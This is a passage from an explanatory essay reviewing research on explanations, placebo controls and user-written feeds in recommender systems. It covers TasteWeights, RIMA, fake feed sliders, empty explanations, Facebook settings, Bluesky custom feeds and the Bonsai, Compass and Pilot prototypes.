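2. In the inspection stage, some participants in each group saw only a list of ten recommended bands. The others saw a graph that linked their own likes to their friends and their friends to the recommendations.

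Participants set the weights before they saw any recommendations, although the original TasteWeights lets people adjust the weights while they view the recommendations. The experiment therefore tested explanation and control separately, but it didn't test the live preview that Shneiderman's argument is about.

Both the graph and the controls made the system easier to understand. Adjusting friends raised understanding by 0.58 standard deviations and adjusting bands by 0.39, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. In the statistical model that Knijnenburg and colleagues fitted, people who understood the system better felt more in control, and people who felt more in control thought the recommendations were better. People who felt more in control or thought the recommendations were better were also more satisfied. Overall, the graph raised satisfaction by about 0.41 standard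 deviations.

The evidence is strongest for the effects of the graph and the controls, because the researchers decided who got which version. The evidence linking understanding, control and quality is weaker because it comes from a questionnaire that people answered at the end. Someone who liked the bands might have reported more control than she had.

The graph gave users no extra influence over the recommendations, yet in the model it raised perceived control by making the system easier to understand. The effects of the graph and the controls were also additive, which implies that the graph made even people without controls feel more in control. Since these people could not change the recommendations during the experiment, the graph seems to have reassured them rather than given them actual control.

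People who saw the graph also said they already knew more of the recommended bands, although the graph did not affect which bands TasteWeights chose. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that seeing a friend's name reminded people of bands they had come across before, perhaps at that friend's house. Recognising more bands was associated with higher perceived control but, other things being equal, lower satisfaction, since familiar bands leave less to discover.

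The ratings provide little evidence that the controls got people better music. People without controls rated their recommendations 3.27 stars out of 5 on average, compared with 3.38 for those who adjusted friends and 3.15 for those who adjusted bands. The difference between the two kinds of control was statistically significant but small.

### Explaining the profile or the recommendation

TasteWeights put the user's likes and her recommendations in one graph. RIMA, a research system from the University of Duisburg-Essen, explains the two separately. It infers a researcher's interests from her publications and tweets, and recommends other tweets based on those interests.

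In *Input or Output* (2021), Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues compared explanations of the user profile with explanations of the recommended tweets, each at three levels of detail. The basic profile explanation showed where an interest had come from, the intermediate one highlighted the passages that mentioned it, and the advanced one used an example to show how the software extracts interests. The basic tweet explanation used colours and a score to show how well the tweet matched the user's interests. The intermediate one compared each interest with the tweet's keywords in a heat map, and the advanced one used an example to show how the matching works.

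Thirty-one people with at least one scientific publication rated all six explanations. These are some of the averages, out of 5:

| The explanation helps the user ... | Profile: basic | Profile: intermediate | Profile: advanced | Tweet: basic | Tweet: intermediate | Tweet: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what recommendations are based on | 3.97 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 3.74 | 4.16 | 3.87 |
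| Judge how well they match her interests | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.39 |
| Judge this faster | 3.52 | 3.32 | 3.10 | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.13 |
| Give feedback on her preferences | 3.29 | 3.03 | 3.06 | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.10 |

Explanations of the tweets were better for judging recommendations. The advanced explanations took longer to use than the simpler ones, and more detail did not steadily improve understanding. For the tweets, the heat map scored highest, although participants complained that some text in the advanced version was too small to read.

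The study found no significant differences on the measure in the last row, which matters most for steering. Researchers had assumed that letting people see their profile would make it easier to correct. Several participants said the heat map had helped them find the errors behind unwanted tweets.

That makes sense, because users may not notice a mistake in a profile until it produces a bad recommendation. Suppose a computer scientist sees "networks" in her list of interests and has no objection. She discovers that RIMA has matched the word to the wrong meaning only when it recommends tweets about television networks. The layout may also have put the profile explanations at a disadvantage, because they were on a different page from the recommendations.

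Participants rated RIMA 3.65 out of 5 for how in control they felt when telling it what they wanted. They gave it only 2.81 for how well it identified their interests and 2.77 for how easy it made finding interesting tweets. Users can evidently feel able to tell a recommender what they want even when it doesn't help them much to find it.

A later version of RIMA, which recommends scientific papers, comes closer to Shneiderman's idea. In *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details*, Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023) describe a "What if?" button that lets users add interests, remove them or change their weights. Colours on a bar chart then show whether each paper would still be recommended, so the user can see the effect of a correction to her profile before she relies on it.

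The 14 students and researchers who tried this version were generally favourable about it in interviews. However, the interviewers mostly asked about choosing how much detail to see in an explanation, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the preview helped anyone get better papers. Five people who had tested an earlier prototype were happy to have the preview behind a button, since they didn't expect to use it often.

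### Explanation without control

*Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people feel more in control when a system explains itself but gives them nothing to adjust. The 161 participants got different levels of transparency and control. The controls covered what data the system collected and how closely it tailored content to them.

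Combining transparency with controls increased people's sense of agency, especially when the controls acted directly on the results. Transparency alone was not enough to give them that sense, and it could even leave them feeling less powerful than if the system had only shown them its results.

This seems to contradict the TasteWeights experiment, in which a graph without controls apparently made people feel more in control. The results may differ because the graph showed people their friends' taste in music, which is fairly pleasant to see, whereas an account of what data a system collects is more likely to remind people that the system is monitoring them. Without a control, they can't do anything about the monitoring.

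As with the News Feed explanations, feeling less powerful could also mean that the explanation had worked. But the experiment was about people's sense of agency, so it doesn't show whether those with controls got content they preferred.

In their later interviews with 19 people, Wu and colleagues used a clickable mock-up that looked like TikTok. Its settings let users weight five kinds of data, such as search history and demographics, and favour recent or older behaviour. Another slider mixed random videos into the feed, and users could save combinations of settings as "modes" for work or relaxation. A coloured icon on each post showed which kind of data had contributed most to the recommendation.

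Participants rated the apps they normally used at 2.77 out of 5 for control and the mock-up at 4.51. For transparency, the scores were 2.95 and 4.63. The differences are very large, but the mock-up only simulated a working app, so participants were rating how they expected the controls to work. They were also comparing a new design, which the researchers had just walked them through, with their general impressions of apps that had annoyed them.

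Wu and colleagues built the mock-up to provoke discussion. One participant said that disclosure without the power to act creates an "illusion of control". Others trusted the platform more just because the options existed, even if they might never use them. One noticed that having so many controls made her think less about whether the company was selling her data. A settings page could therefore reassure people about a problem without helping to solve it.

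### The work of being in control

A preview reduces the guesswork in changing a setting, but the user still has to decide what to try and whether she likes the result. If each of the five kinds of data in the mock-up had just three possible weights, she could preview any of 243 combinations but would be unlikely to want to compare them all.

Six of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed anticipated that users might avoid the modes if they were hidden, hard to understand or too much work, and seven preferred to start with ready-made ones. One said that checking the icons could "feel troublesome" when she only wanted to browse. Few had explored the settings in the apps they already used. Some didn't expect the settings to help, others had trouble finding them, and one hadn't known they existed.

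Adjusting controls can also leave people with less attention for the recommendations. In the TasteWeights experiment, people who had adjusted bands looked at the results for about 11 seconds less than people without controls, and those who had adjusted friends looked for about 23 seconds less. This offset part of the improvement in understanding that the controls had brought. The graph increased the time people spent looking at the results by about seven seconds.

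Outside the laboratory, many people leave such controls alone. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) let MovieLens users choose which algorithm produced their recommendations, and 25% of users tried the feature, according to the site's records. Ekstrand and colleagues call this a substantial share, which it is for an optional setting. But MovieLens probably attracts people with an unusual interest in recommendations, so the figure could well be lower elsewhere.

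*Out of control?* reports an experiment in which 248 people used a news recommender. Those who could adjust its settings felt more in control but were no more satisfied, and they made little use of the settings. People can value having a setting they rarely use, but it doesn't change their news unless they use it, however much control they feel they have.

Low use limits Shneiderman's argument more than it refutes it, because exploring outcomes in advance can reduce the need for later explanations only for people who explore. Knijnenburg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that novices may prefer to give up control for simplicity. Those users will still need a reason next to a recommendation that surprises them, and it will be more useful with a way to respond.

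Designers can also require less work from the user. On the social network Bluesky, people can describe the feed they want in plain language. One participant in the mock-up study wanted to pick a post she liked and have the app recommend similar ones for the next three hours. She wouldn't have to find a settings page or guess how the software had classified her interests, and if she disliked the results, the change would expire on its own.

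## A feed slider that did nothing

Researchers can test whether a control merely reassures people by giving them one that doesn't work. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) did this with a Twitter feed and a slider labelled "Popularity". Moving the working slider filtered the posts by popularity, while moving the placebo slider brought up posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had a slider, whether or not the slider worked.

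Vaccaro and colleagues ran an interview study and an online study in which Twitter users tried more than one version of the feed. The feed showed ten posts at a time, and the slider had no explanation beyond its label. The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider, a large effect for a control that does nothing useful.

With both versions of the slider, people often blamed themselves when the posts didn't match the setting. They also easily found ways to explain how an unexpected post fitted the setting after all. Someone who asks for unpopular posts and gets one with 40,000 likes might decide she has misunderstood what "popular" means. A user who thinks this way has no reason to complain or look for a better control, so the company may never learn that anything is wrong.

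Vaccaro and colleagues also asked how people managed their own feeds outside the experiment. Using the available settings had little effect on their satisfaction, and people often improvised, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. In her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that another formal means of control, letting people appeal against content moderation decisions, did not make the system seem fairer or more trustworthy to them.

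### Running the experiment again

Vaccaro also worked on a larger follow-up, by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, which tested four possible reasons for the effect:

- Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed, so they feel that it has.
- Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking on things with satisfaction, whatever the click does.
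- Sovereignty: people like having the option, even if they don't use it.
- Randomness: shuffling makes the feed more varied, which people enjoy.

If the last reason were correct, the slider would not have been a true placebo, because it would have made the feed better.

The main experiment used 762 people from a random sample of US adults. Each picked some topics and browsed tweets about them for 60 seconds, in one of five versions of the feed:

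| Version | People | Used the control |
|---|---|---|
| No control, chronological order | 66 | – |
| No control, shuffled order | 66 | – |
| Working slider | 254 | 80 |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 64 |
| Button that swaps the first two threads | 150 | 43 |

The working slider had seven positions, each showing one seventh of the threads, grouped by number of likes. The placebo shuffled the threads and divided them into seven equal parts. Both sliders started switched off, so people who ignored them saw an ordinary chronological feed. Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were and how much in control they felt.

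All five groups were about equally satisfied. The largest estimated difference, between the working slider and the shuffled feed without a slider, was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The placebo's estimated advantage over no slider was smaller than that, compared with about one point in 2018.

That average includes everyone who had the placebo slider, but only 28% of them used it. Even if each person who used it had gained a full point, the group's average would have risen by only 0.28. The main experiment's results don't rule out an increase that small.

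But two smaller follow-ups make this unlikely. Hsu and colleagues analysed 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds, some of whom tried several versions in turn, as in 2018. People used the working slider in 64% of the sessions that offered it, so if using it had added a full point, the average would have risen by 0.64. The estimated average gain was zero, and the true gain was very probably no more than 0.43.

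People who used a slider felt slightly more in control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied. In the main experiment, using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and it did at least as well on this measure as the working slider. Some participants evidently felt in control even though every tweet showed its number of likes, which they could have used to check whether the slider was sorting by popularity.

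Neither the swap button nor the shuffled order made people noticeably more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues conclude that expectations are the best explanation, but mainly by elimination. They chose not to measure expectations because asking people about their expectations can change them. Participants also decided whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

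In the follow-ups with Twitter users, people who had a slider but didn't use it also tended to feel more in control than people without one, though they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these people meant they could have changed the feed, whereas those who used the slider meant they had changed it. The main experiment didn't show this pattern, so it may be a fluke.

The results may differ from those of 2018 because people in the original study saw only ten posts unless they moved the slider, which brought up new ones even when it was a placebo. In the later experiments, people could get more posts by scrolling. If this explains the difference, the original placebo had its effect partly because it refreshed the feed. Hsu and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

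A weak effect would also fit a much larger body of evidence on choice. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, expecting to find a robust illusion of control. They found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. The exceptions came from people who already believed, wrongly, that identical options were different. A slider labelled "Popularity" gives people a reason to believe that its positions are different too.

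### Settings that people can't find or misunderstand

People can also have false beliefs about settings that work. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people which of 35 listed settings existed on Facebook, 11 of which were made up. Participants got an average of 23 right, one fewer than if they had said that every setting existed. About half (38 people) did no better than chance at telling real settings from invented ones. Those who spent more time on Facebook, or had a job that involved it, were more confident but no more accurate.

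The researchers then asked 36 people to find six real settings on their own Facebook accounts, including one for turning off birthday notifications and one for prioritising a friend's posts. Everyone struggled with at least one. Many reasonably looked for the birthday setting under "Events", but it wasn't there.

Ten people who were asked to permanently delete their account chose "deactivate" instead, which is temporary. Eight of them thought it would delete the account. Deactivation is a real option, but like a sham control, it would have left these eight sure they had done something they hadn't. During the study, Facebook moved the two options next to each other for some users. None of the four participants who saw the new layout made the mistake, though four is too few to show that the layout was why.

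After the search, the researchers took people on a tour of Facebook's feed settings and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Of the 35 people, 33 changed at least one setting, and 20 removed an interest that Facebook had inferred for advertisers, usually because it was wrong. So people who neglect settings in everyday use may still care about them. But having a researcher ask about each setting must have encouraged changes. Eight people thought that changing their ad settings would get them fewer ads, when it would only get them different ones.

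### Reasons with no information in them

Explanations can also be placebos. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got explanations with some content, for example that the algorithm used the mother's details to calculate how many calories she needed.

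These are the median ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations raised trust, and they were as effective as real ones at making people feel they had understood the algorithm. But the mock-up only simulated personal recommendations, with no algorithm behind them, so the "real" explanations were not faithful either.

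The app then recommended salad for lunch. Nobody without an explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten people in each of the other groups. The empty reason may have changed what people chose, but the sentence beside the meals also contained a promise that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise instead of the reason. With only ten people per group, the difference could also be due to chance, and Eiband and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

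Ooge, Kato and Verbert got a different result in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, with 37 teenagers using a website that recommended maths exercises. Students given the empty explanation were told that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. Those given the real one saw how many attempts they would probably need, with a chart of how many attempts other students had taken. Real explanations raised an overall measure of trust compared with both empty explanations and none. Empty explanations made no significant difference, and the students who got them gave the lowest median ratings for the website's competence and integrity. Ooge and colleagues also cite work on image recognition by Nourani (2019), in which empty explanations made a system seem less accurate.

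The students saw an explanation after each of five exercises, so they had more chances to notice that it was empty. They also knew how hard they had found the exercises. Both studies are small, though, and support at most the conclusion that empty explanations sometimes increase trust.

### Why people don't notice

A broken feed control is harder to notice than a broken lift button. A feed changes all the time anyway, so a user who sees different posts after pressing a button can easily think the button caused the change.

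Suppose a fifth of the posts in a feed are about sport, arriving at random. A user sees four sport posts out of ten, gets annoyed and presses a "See less" button that does nothing. There is still about an 88% chance that her next ten posts will include fewer than four about sport. She pressed the button after an unusually bad run, so the next one would probably have been better anyway.

A working button that halved the share of sports posts would increase that chance to about 99%. Whether or not the button works, she will probably see an improvement and credit the button. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need to compare about 200 posts from a feed where she had pressed the button with 200 from one where she hadn't.

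But she has only one feed, and people don't normally get a comparison like the one Eslami and colleagues provided with FeedVis.

Delays make it even harder to judge a control. The slider that Hsu and colleagues tested changed the feed at once, but a button such as "See less like this" affects later posts for an unknown length of time. Some settings also expire. Facebook users who switched their feed to "Most Recent" did not know it would go back to "Top Stories" after a while. A TikTok user who sees unwanted videos return weeks after she pressed "Not interested" can't tell whether the button has failed, the instruction has expired or she has been watching the wrong things.

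### Is feeling in control worth having?

Placebo buttons are common outside social media. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago and that many office thermostats probably do nothing. The defence of the crossing buttons is that people are happier to wait when they feel in control, even if pressing the button doesn't affect the traffic lights.

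This defence is reasonable for a crossing button, because everyone who presses it wants the same thing and the lights will change anyway. But people want different things from a feed, and a man who presses a "See less" button that does nothing will keep getting the betting videos he wanted to avoid. He also has less reason to look for a control that works. Someone who uses a fake popularity slider while reading the news may come away with a false idea of what other people are reading.

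Hsu and colleagues think placebo controls in social media are rarely ethical. One exception they allow is a platform ignoring a request for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, on the grounds that she would approve of being protected this way. If she would, the platform could ask her beforehand or tell her that it limits such videos, and it wouldn't need to deceive her.

The 2025 results also weaken the case for placebos, because if a fake slider makes people only about a tenth of a point happier, there is little benefit to weigh against the deception. People who discover that one setting is fake may also stop trusting the real ones. One participant in the 2020 study already expected that turning off ad personalisation would be useless: "I bet that I would still somehow get targeted ads."

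The feeling of control is more plausibly valuable when the control works. A user may be glad to know that she could remove betting videos from her feed even if she never does. But designers don't need to offer a control for everything. Hsu (2024), in *Building better settings for online content curation*, found that users don't want direct control over every part of what they see.

### Measuring both kinds of control

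A typical study compares a new control with having no control at all. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2024) point out that this can't separate the effect of what a system does from the effect of people's beliefs about it, and recommend adding a sham version. Suppose a researcher randomly gives people one of three versions of a "See less sport" button, with these invented results:

| Version | Satisfaction (out of 7) | Share of posts about sport |
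|---|---|---|
| No button | 4.0 | 20% |
| Sham button | 4.5 | 20% |
| Working button | 4.6 | 10% |

Without the sham, the researcher would credit the working button with raising satisfaction by 0.6 points. The sham shows that people would have gained 0.5 of those points from a button that did nothing. The last column is also needed because it shows that the working button gave people real control over sports posts, even though it made them barely happier than the sham did.

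A sham control must look like a real one but do nothing. The random slider in the 2018 study didn't meet this requirement because it brought up new posts. Mozilla's placebo button was a better sham because it sent nothing to YouTube. Eiband and colleagues recommend the same approach for explanations, using empty explanations as an additional comparison.

Collins explains in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that people who have no control can overestimate it but can't underestimate it. If researchers test only sham controls, the only mistake they can find is too much faith in controls. Mozilla's volunteers made the opposite mistake with YouTube's real buttons, which they thought had no effect.

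Asking people to predict what a setting will do can reveal both mistakes. Suppose one user expects the working button in the table to cut sport from 20% of her feed to 5%, and another expects no change. If the share actually falls to 10%, the first user overestimated the button's effect by 5 percentage points and the second underestimated it by 10. The question needs careful wording because, Hsu and colleagues warn, asking people how good a feature will be can change what they expect of it. They suggest that auditors ask people why they use a feature or how they think it works, then compare the answers with what it does.

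Researchers could also show people two feeds, one produced with their chosen setting and one without it, and ask which is which. Random guessing would be right half the time. If someone using a working control does no better than that but still says she feels in control, the feeling isn't based on anything she can see in the feed.

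## Bluesky feeds that users write themselves

People can't tell whether a feed setting works partly because the company offering the setting also does the ranking. Bluesky, which has more than 45 million users, lets outsiders rank posts. Anyone can publish a "custom feed", and anyone else can subscribe to it. When a subscriber opens the feed, the Bluesky app gets a list of posts from the feed's own server and displays them. Posts on Bluesky are public and shared over an open protocol, so a custom feed can include posts from anywhere on the network, even ones that Bluesky's own ranking would have left out.

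Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023. According to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026), its developers wanted an "open and diverse marketplace of algorithms". If users can switch to a competing feed, no single company decides what everybody sees.

Most custom feeds are small and simple. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 40,398 of them in April 2024, and there are now more than 100,000. Of the 88,302 that Zhou and colleagues analysed, 44% had no likes, and the median for the rest was three. Likes are a stand-in for subscribers, because Bluesky doesn't reveal who reads a feed. They also interviewed 24 feed creators, 23 of whom selected posts by keyword. Some said they weren't sure how their own filters worked. The most liked custom feed is now a "For You" feed that personalises itself automatically, so letting people choose their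 algorithm doesn't necessarily lead them away from automatic personalisation.

Subscribers to someone else's feed choose a ranking but don't write it. Researchers have built prototypes in which users first state what they want and the software then ranks posts accordingly. Earlier adjustable recommenders mostly offered a fixed set of sliders. These prototypes also use language models to interpret ordinary sentences. Bluesky is trying the same idea with Attie, an app that was still invite-only in March (The Next Web, 2026).

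### Describing a feed in a few sentences

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, built a system that turns a written description into a Bluesky feed:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, converts the description into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit all of these.
2. Bonsai collects recent posts from the sources.
3. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the list, and Bonsai drops any that score 0.
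4. Bonsai orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using one of four mixtures that the user can choose from.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. One had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky but still saw political posts. With Bonsai, this participant could read researchers' posts about their work without seeing their posts about politics. Another was glad they could like or reply to posts without worrying about the effect on future recommendations.

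Five participants were satisfied with their first feed and barely edited it. Four put more work into theirs and thought the effort was worthwhile. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. Participants loaded their Bonsai feeds between 8 and 264 times a week, but they had volunteered for a study and received a $50 gift card, so these counts are weak evidence of how many people would use such a tool unprompted. The study also had no comparison feed. Seven annotators judged 70% of a sample of posts relevant to the users' instructions and said 7% should have been excluded.

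One participant asked for new accounts that people they already followed were following, and for people in their area. Bonsai had no data for either request but produced a feed anyway. Those instructions worked much like the placebo slider, since the posts changed and the user had to find out from the results that the request had failed. El Malki and colleagues say future versions should be clearer about what the system can't do.

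Other participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. One tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when the people living through it couldn't ignore it. Several said they would rather give examples of posts they liked.

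### Interviewing the user first

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this difficulty the "articulation gap". To address it, they have a language model interview users about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. One person had asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours. The model asked which leagues, and the answer (American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts) helped to produce a feed without the soccer that had filled the first one.

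The researchers tested the interview with 400 people in the United States. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed they would like. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description, with instructions to consider much the same things the interviewer asked about. Each person then saw the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, side by side and in random order.

| Basis of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
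|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their own first descriptions. The group with written instructions also made a second attempt but showed no significant preference for the result, which suggests that people don't favour a feed simply because they have worked on it for longer. However, the interview took more time, and participants may have guessed which feed it had produced.

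Some users who preferred their first feed found the interview version repetitive. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview than before it. The software chose from at most 20,000 posts, so a detailed description could rule out nearly all the suitable ones, leaving the feed to fill with whatever remained.

It is also unclear how much the interview created preferences rather than uncovering them. Participants often repeated the language model's suggestions in their answers, sometimes by copying and pasting. Popowski and colleagues accept that suggestions shape what people want and recommend presenting the suggestions as provisional. A good librarian's questions also shape what people want, but a company that earns money from certain posts would have a reason to choose examples that favor those posts. The study took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether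 people would still have liked their feeds a week later.

### Asking while people browse

People may not know what they want from a feed until they see something they don't want. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore collects preferences during browsing. The browser extension runs on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, not Bluesky. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests a preference to avoid video games. When it can't determine whether a video fits an existing preference, it prompts the user to clarify.

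YouTube doesn't let outsiders replace its ranking, so Compass works around it. The extension removes unwanted videos from the page and sometimes inserts wanted ones. It also searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab, which turns the user's explicit instructions into the implicit signals of interest that YouTube already uses.

In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass, and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. The Compass users averaged 11.5 refinements each to their preferences. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the system was there. About 49% of the videos in the Compass feeds matched what people had asked to see more of, compared with 20% in the other group. Compass users also felt more in control. The two groups did not differ significantly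 in how many unwanted videos they saw.

The study can't separate the effect of the prompts for reflection from that of the background simulations, which Compass also ran more often, about 21 times per person compared with six. Some refinements may also have broadened a preference, so that more videos counted as a match. The researchers recruited participants from a university population through personal connections and word of mouth.

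### From a click on a post to a stated rule

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) put the controls inside the feed. Pilot is a modified version of Bluesky's web app. A user who dislikes a post can click on its author or a word in it, and a small editor opens with that name or word already filled in. She can then raise or lower the priority of similar posts, or include or exclude them. Her choice becomes a rule in a list she can read and change.

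A later version added a language model that labels posts by topic and suggests rules when users make requests in plain language. The rules take effect only after the user accepts them. The model never scores or ranks posts.

The ranking itself is deterministic: the same posts, rules, settings and time always produce the same order. Pilot applies the exclusions, then the inclusions, and can sort what is left by this formula:

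Priority = W − g × ln(2 + age in hours)

W is the sum of the weights the user has given to whatever the post matches, and g controls how quickly posts sink as they age. Suppose she gives a weight of +2 to posts that mention gardening. The recency setting determines how long a gardening post stays ahead of a one-hour-old post that matches none of her rules:

| Recency setting | g | Gardening post stays ahead until it is about |
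|---|---|---|
| Fresh first | 2.8 | 4 hours old |
| Balanced | 1.8 | 7 hours old |
| Timeless | 0.5 | 7 days old |

On "Balanced", for example, a seven-hour-old gardening post scores 2 − 1.8 × ln 9 = −1.96, just ahead of the other post's −1.98. The same +2 can therefore give a post a slight boost or almost guarantee that it outranks others, which may be one reason participants found weights hard to set. One called their choice of number "very, very random".

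While ranking, Pilot records which rules each post matched, how much each weight added, how much the post's age subtracted and whether the post was shown or hidden. Its explanations come directly from this record, so they can't include a reason that the ranking didn't use. Users of the full version can also see which rules have the most effect and which match nothing. Pilot keeps its pool of posts for two hours, so changing a rule reorders largely the same posts. This makes the effect of the change much easier to see than in an ordinary feed, where the posts would have changed anyway.

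### More controls without more effort

In the first study, seven people spent about an hour each building feeds with an early version that matched posts only by author and keyword. They used filters when they were certain and weights when they weren't. All seven said they felt more agency than on their usual platforms. Goyal and colleagues treat this as a comment on the interface during a short session.

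Keywords often failed to capture what people meant. Someone who wanted less politics couldn't find words that covered it, so they chose to see less of particular authors instead. Another participant saw a post in a language they couldn't read, guessed which source it came from and removed that source, but nothing changed. The control worked, but the participant didn't have the information to choose the right source.

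For the second study, ten people compared three sets of controls in one session of about 75 minutes:

- The basic set had preference buttons on each post, such as "rarely show".
- The middle set added filters, requests in plain language and a visible list of stored preferences.
- The full set added weights, matching by topic, clickable topics inside posts, explanations and a history that let people undo changes.

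The ranking method stayed the same throughout, and each person started every round with the same sources. With the basic set, seven people saw Pilot misinterpret why they had reacted to a post. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and Pilot inferred that they disliked art and design.

Four people found a smaller set of controls more demanding than a larger one. One spent longer on the full set but said it felt like less effort because they could be so "directed". Pressing a button takes almost no work, but finding out what it did and putting it right can take a lot. These are the numbers of people, out of ten, who agreed with three of the survey statements:

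| Statement | Basic | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could predict what a change would do | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I trusted the tool to interpret my requests | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| The controls got in the way of reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The middle set showed people their rules but not how the rules changed the feed, which may be why participants trusted it least. With ten participants, though, these differences could easily be due to chance.

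Most people who noticed a problem did so by reading the feed, usually because a correction had gone too far. One participant excluded a dietary term and emptied their feed, then got the posts back by matching the topic instead of the word. Another pressed "rarely show" on the wrong post. When the post they had meant to reject came back, they said they would tolerate about two more failures before giving up. Pilot had followed the instruction, but the participant's trust depended on what they could see.

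The study can't show whether the middle or the full set was better, because seven of the ten participants preferred whichever of the two they tried first. Everyone started with the basic set. Of the five who tried the middle set next, three preferred it to the full one, and of the five who tried the full set next, four preferred it to the middle one. Eight of the ten worked or studied in science or technology, and two had also taken part in the first study. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's feed got better.

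Stored rules also need upkeep. One participant expected to spoil their feed with quick reactions and to repair the list of rules every couple of days. Goyal and colleagues call the build-up of outdated or clumsy rules "preference debt".

### What a written description leaves out

A written description also explains why the user doesn't see certain posts, which a label on a post does not. A user who wrote "no football" knows why her feed has none. If football does appear, she knows something has gone wrong and can rewrite her description.

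But the description records only what she asked for, not why GPT-4o gave one post an 8 and another a 4. Even Pilot's explanations, which are faithful to its ranking, can state that a post matched the topic "art" without showing why the language model gave it that label. An explanation attached to an individual post is still useful. Five of Pilot's ten participants said they would open one only when something looked wrong.

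A description also doesn't show which posts the software never considered. Pilot ranks up to 2,000 posts from no more than five sources, and Bonsai begins with up to 100 from each source. If a source is another custom feed, someone else's rules have already filtered it. The Star Wars fan couldn't tell from the description whether the wording, the language model or a shortage of posts caused the problem.

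Six of Pilot's participants wanted changes to the feed as a whole, either more variety, more balance or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts, and one wanted "maybe 10%" of the feed to ignore their preferences. None of the controls could do this, because each rule applied to one kind of post at a time. The interview system had the same limitation.

Two participants were also unsure what would happen if they changed a rule, since Pilot's explanations covered only why a post had appeared. Because the ranking is deterministic, a preview of each change would be fairly easy to add.

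## What six platforms show, and Instagram's editable list of interests

Goyal and colleagues could build exact explanations into Pilot because they had designed its ranking. Most people use apps that offer much less. For *Behind the Feed*, Haoze Guo and Ziqi Wei searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for anything that gave a reason for an automated decision, led to more information about it or let the user respond. They found 210 such "cues", including labels on posts, "Why am I seeing this?" menus, "see less" buttons and settings pages.

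### Where the explanations are

Of the 210 cues, 114 were about ranking. Only 9% of these appeared beside the content. Users had to open a menu to reach 58% of them, and go to the settings or a help document for the other 33%.

Guo and Wei also recorded what each cue was good for. Of the ranking cues, 86% helped users read the system, for example by giving a reason for a recommendation. Just 7% offered a record that users could check, such as a history, and 2% offered a way to contest the decision. Cues about advertising and moderation did better on most counts:

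| Subject of the cue | Number | Beside the content | Record to check | Way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

(The 0% for advertising and the 14% of moderation cues with a record follow from the paper's totals.)

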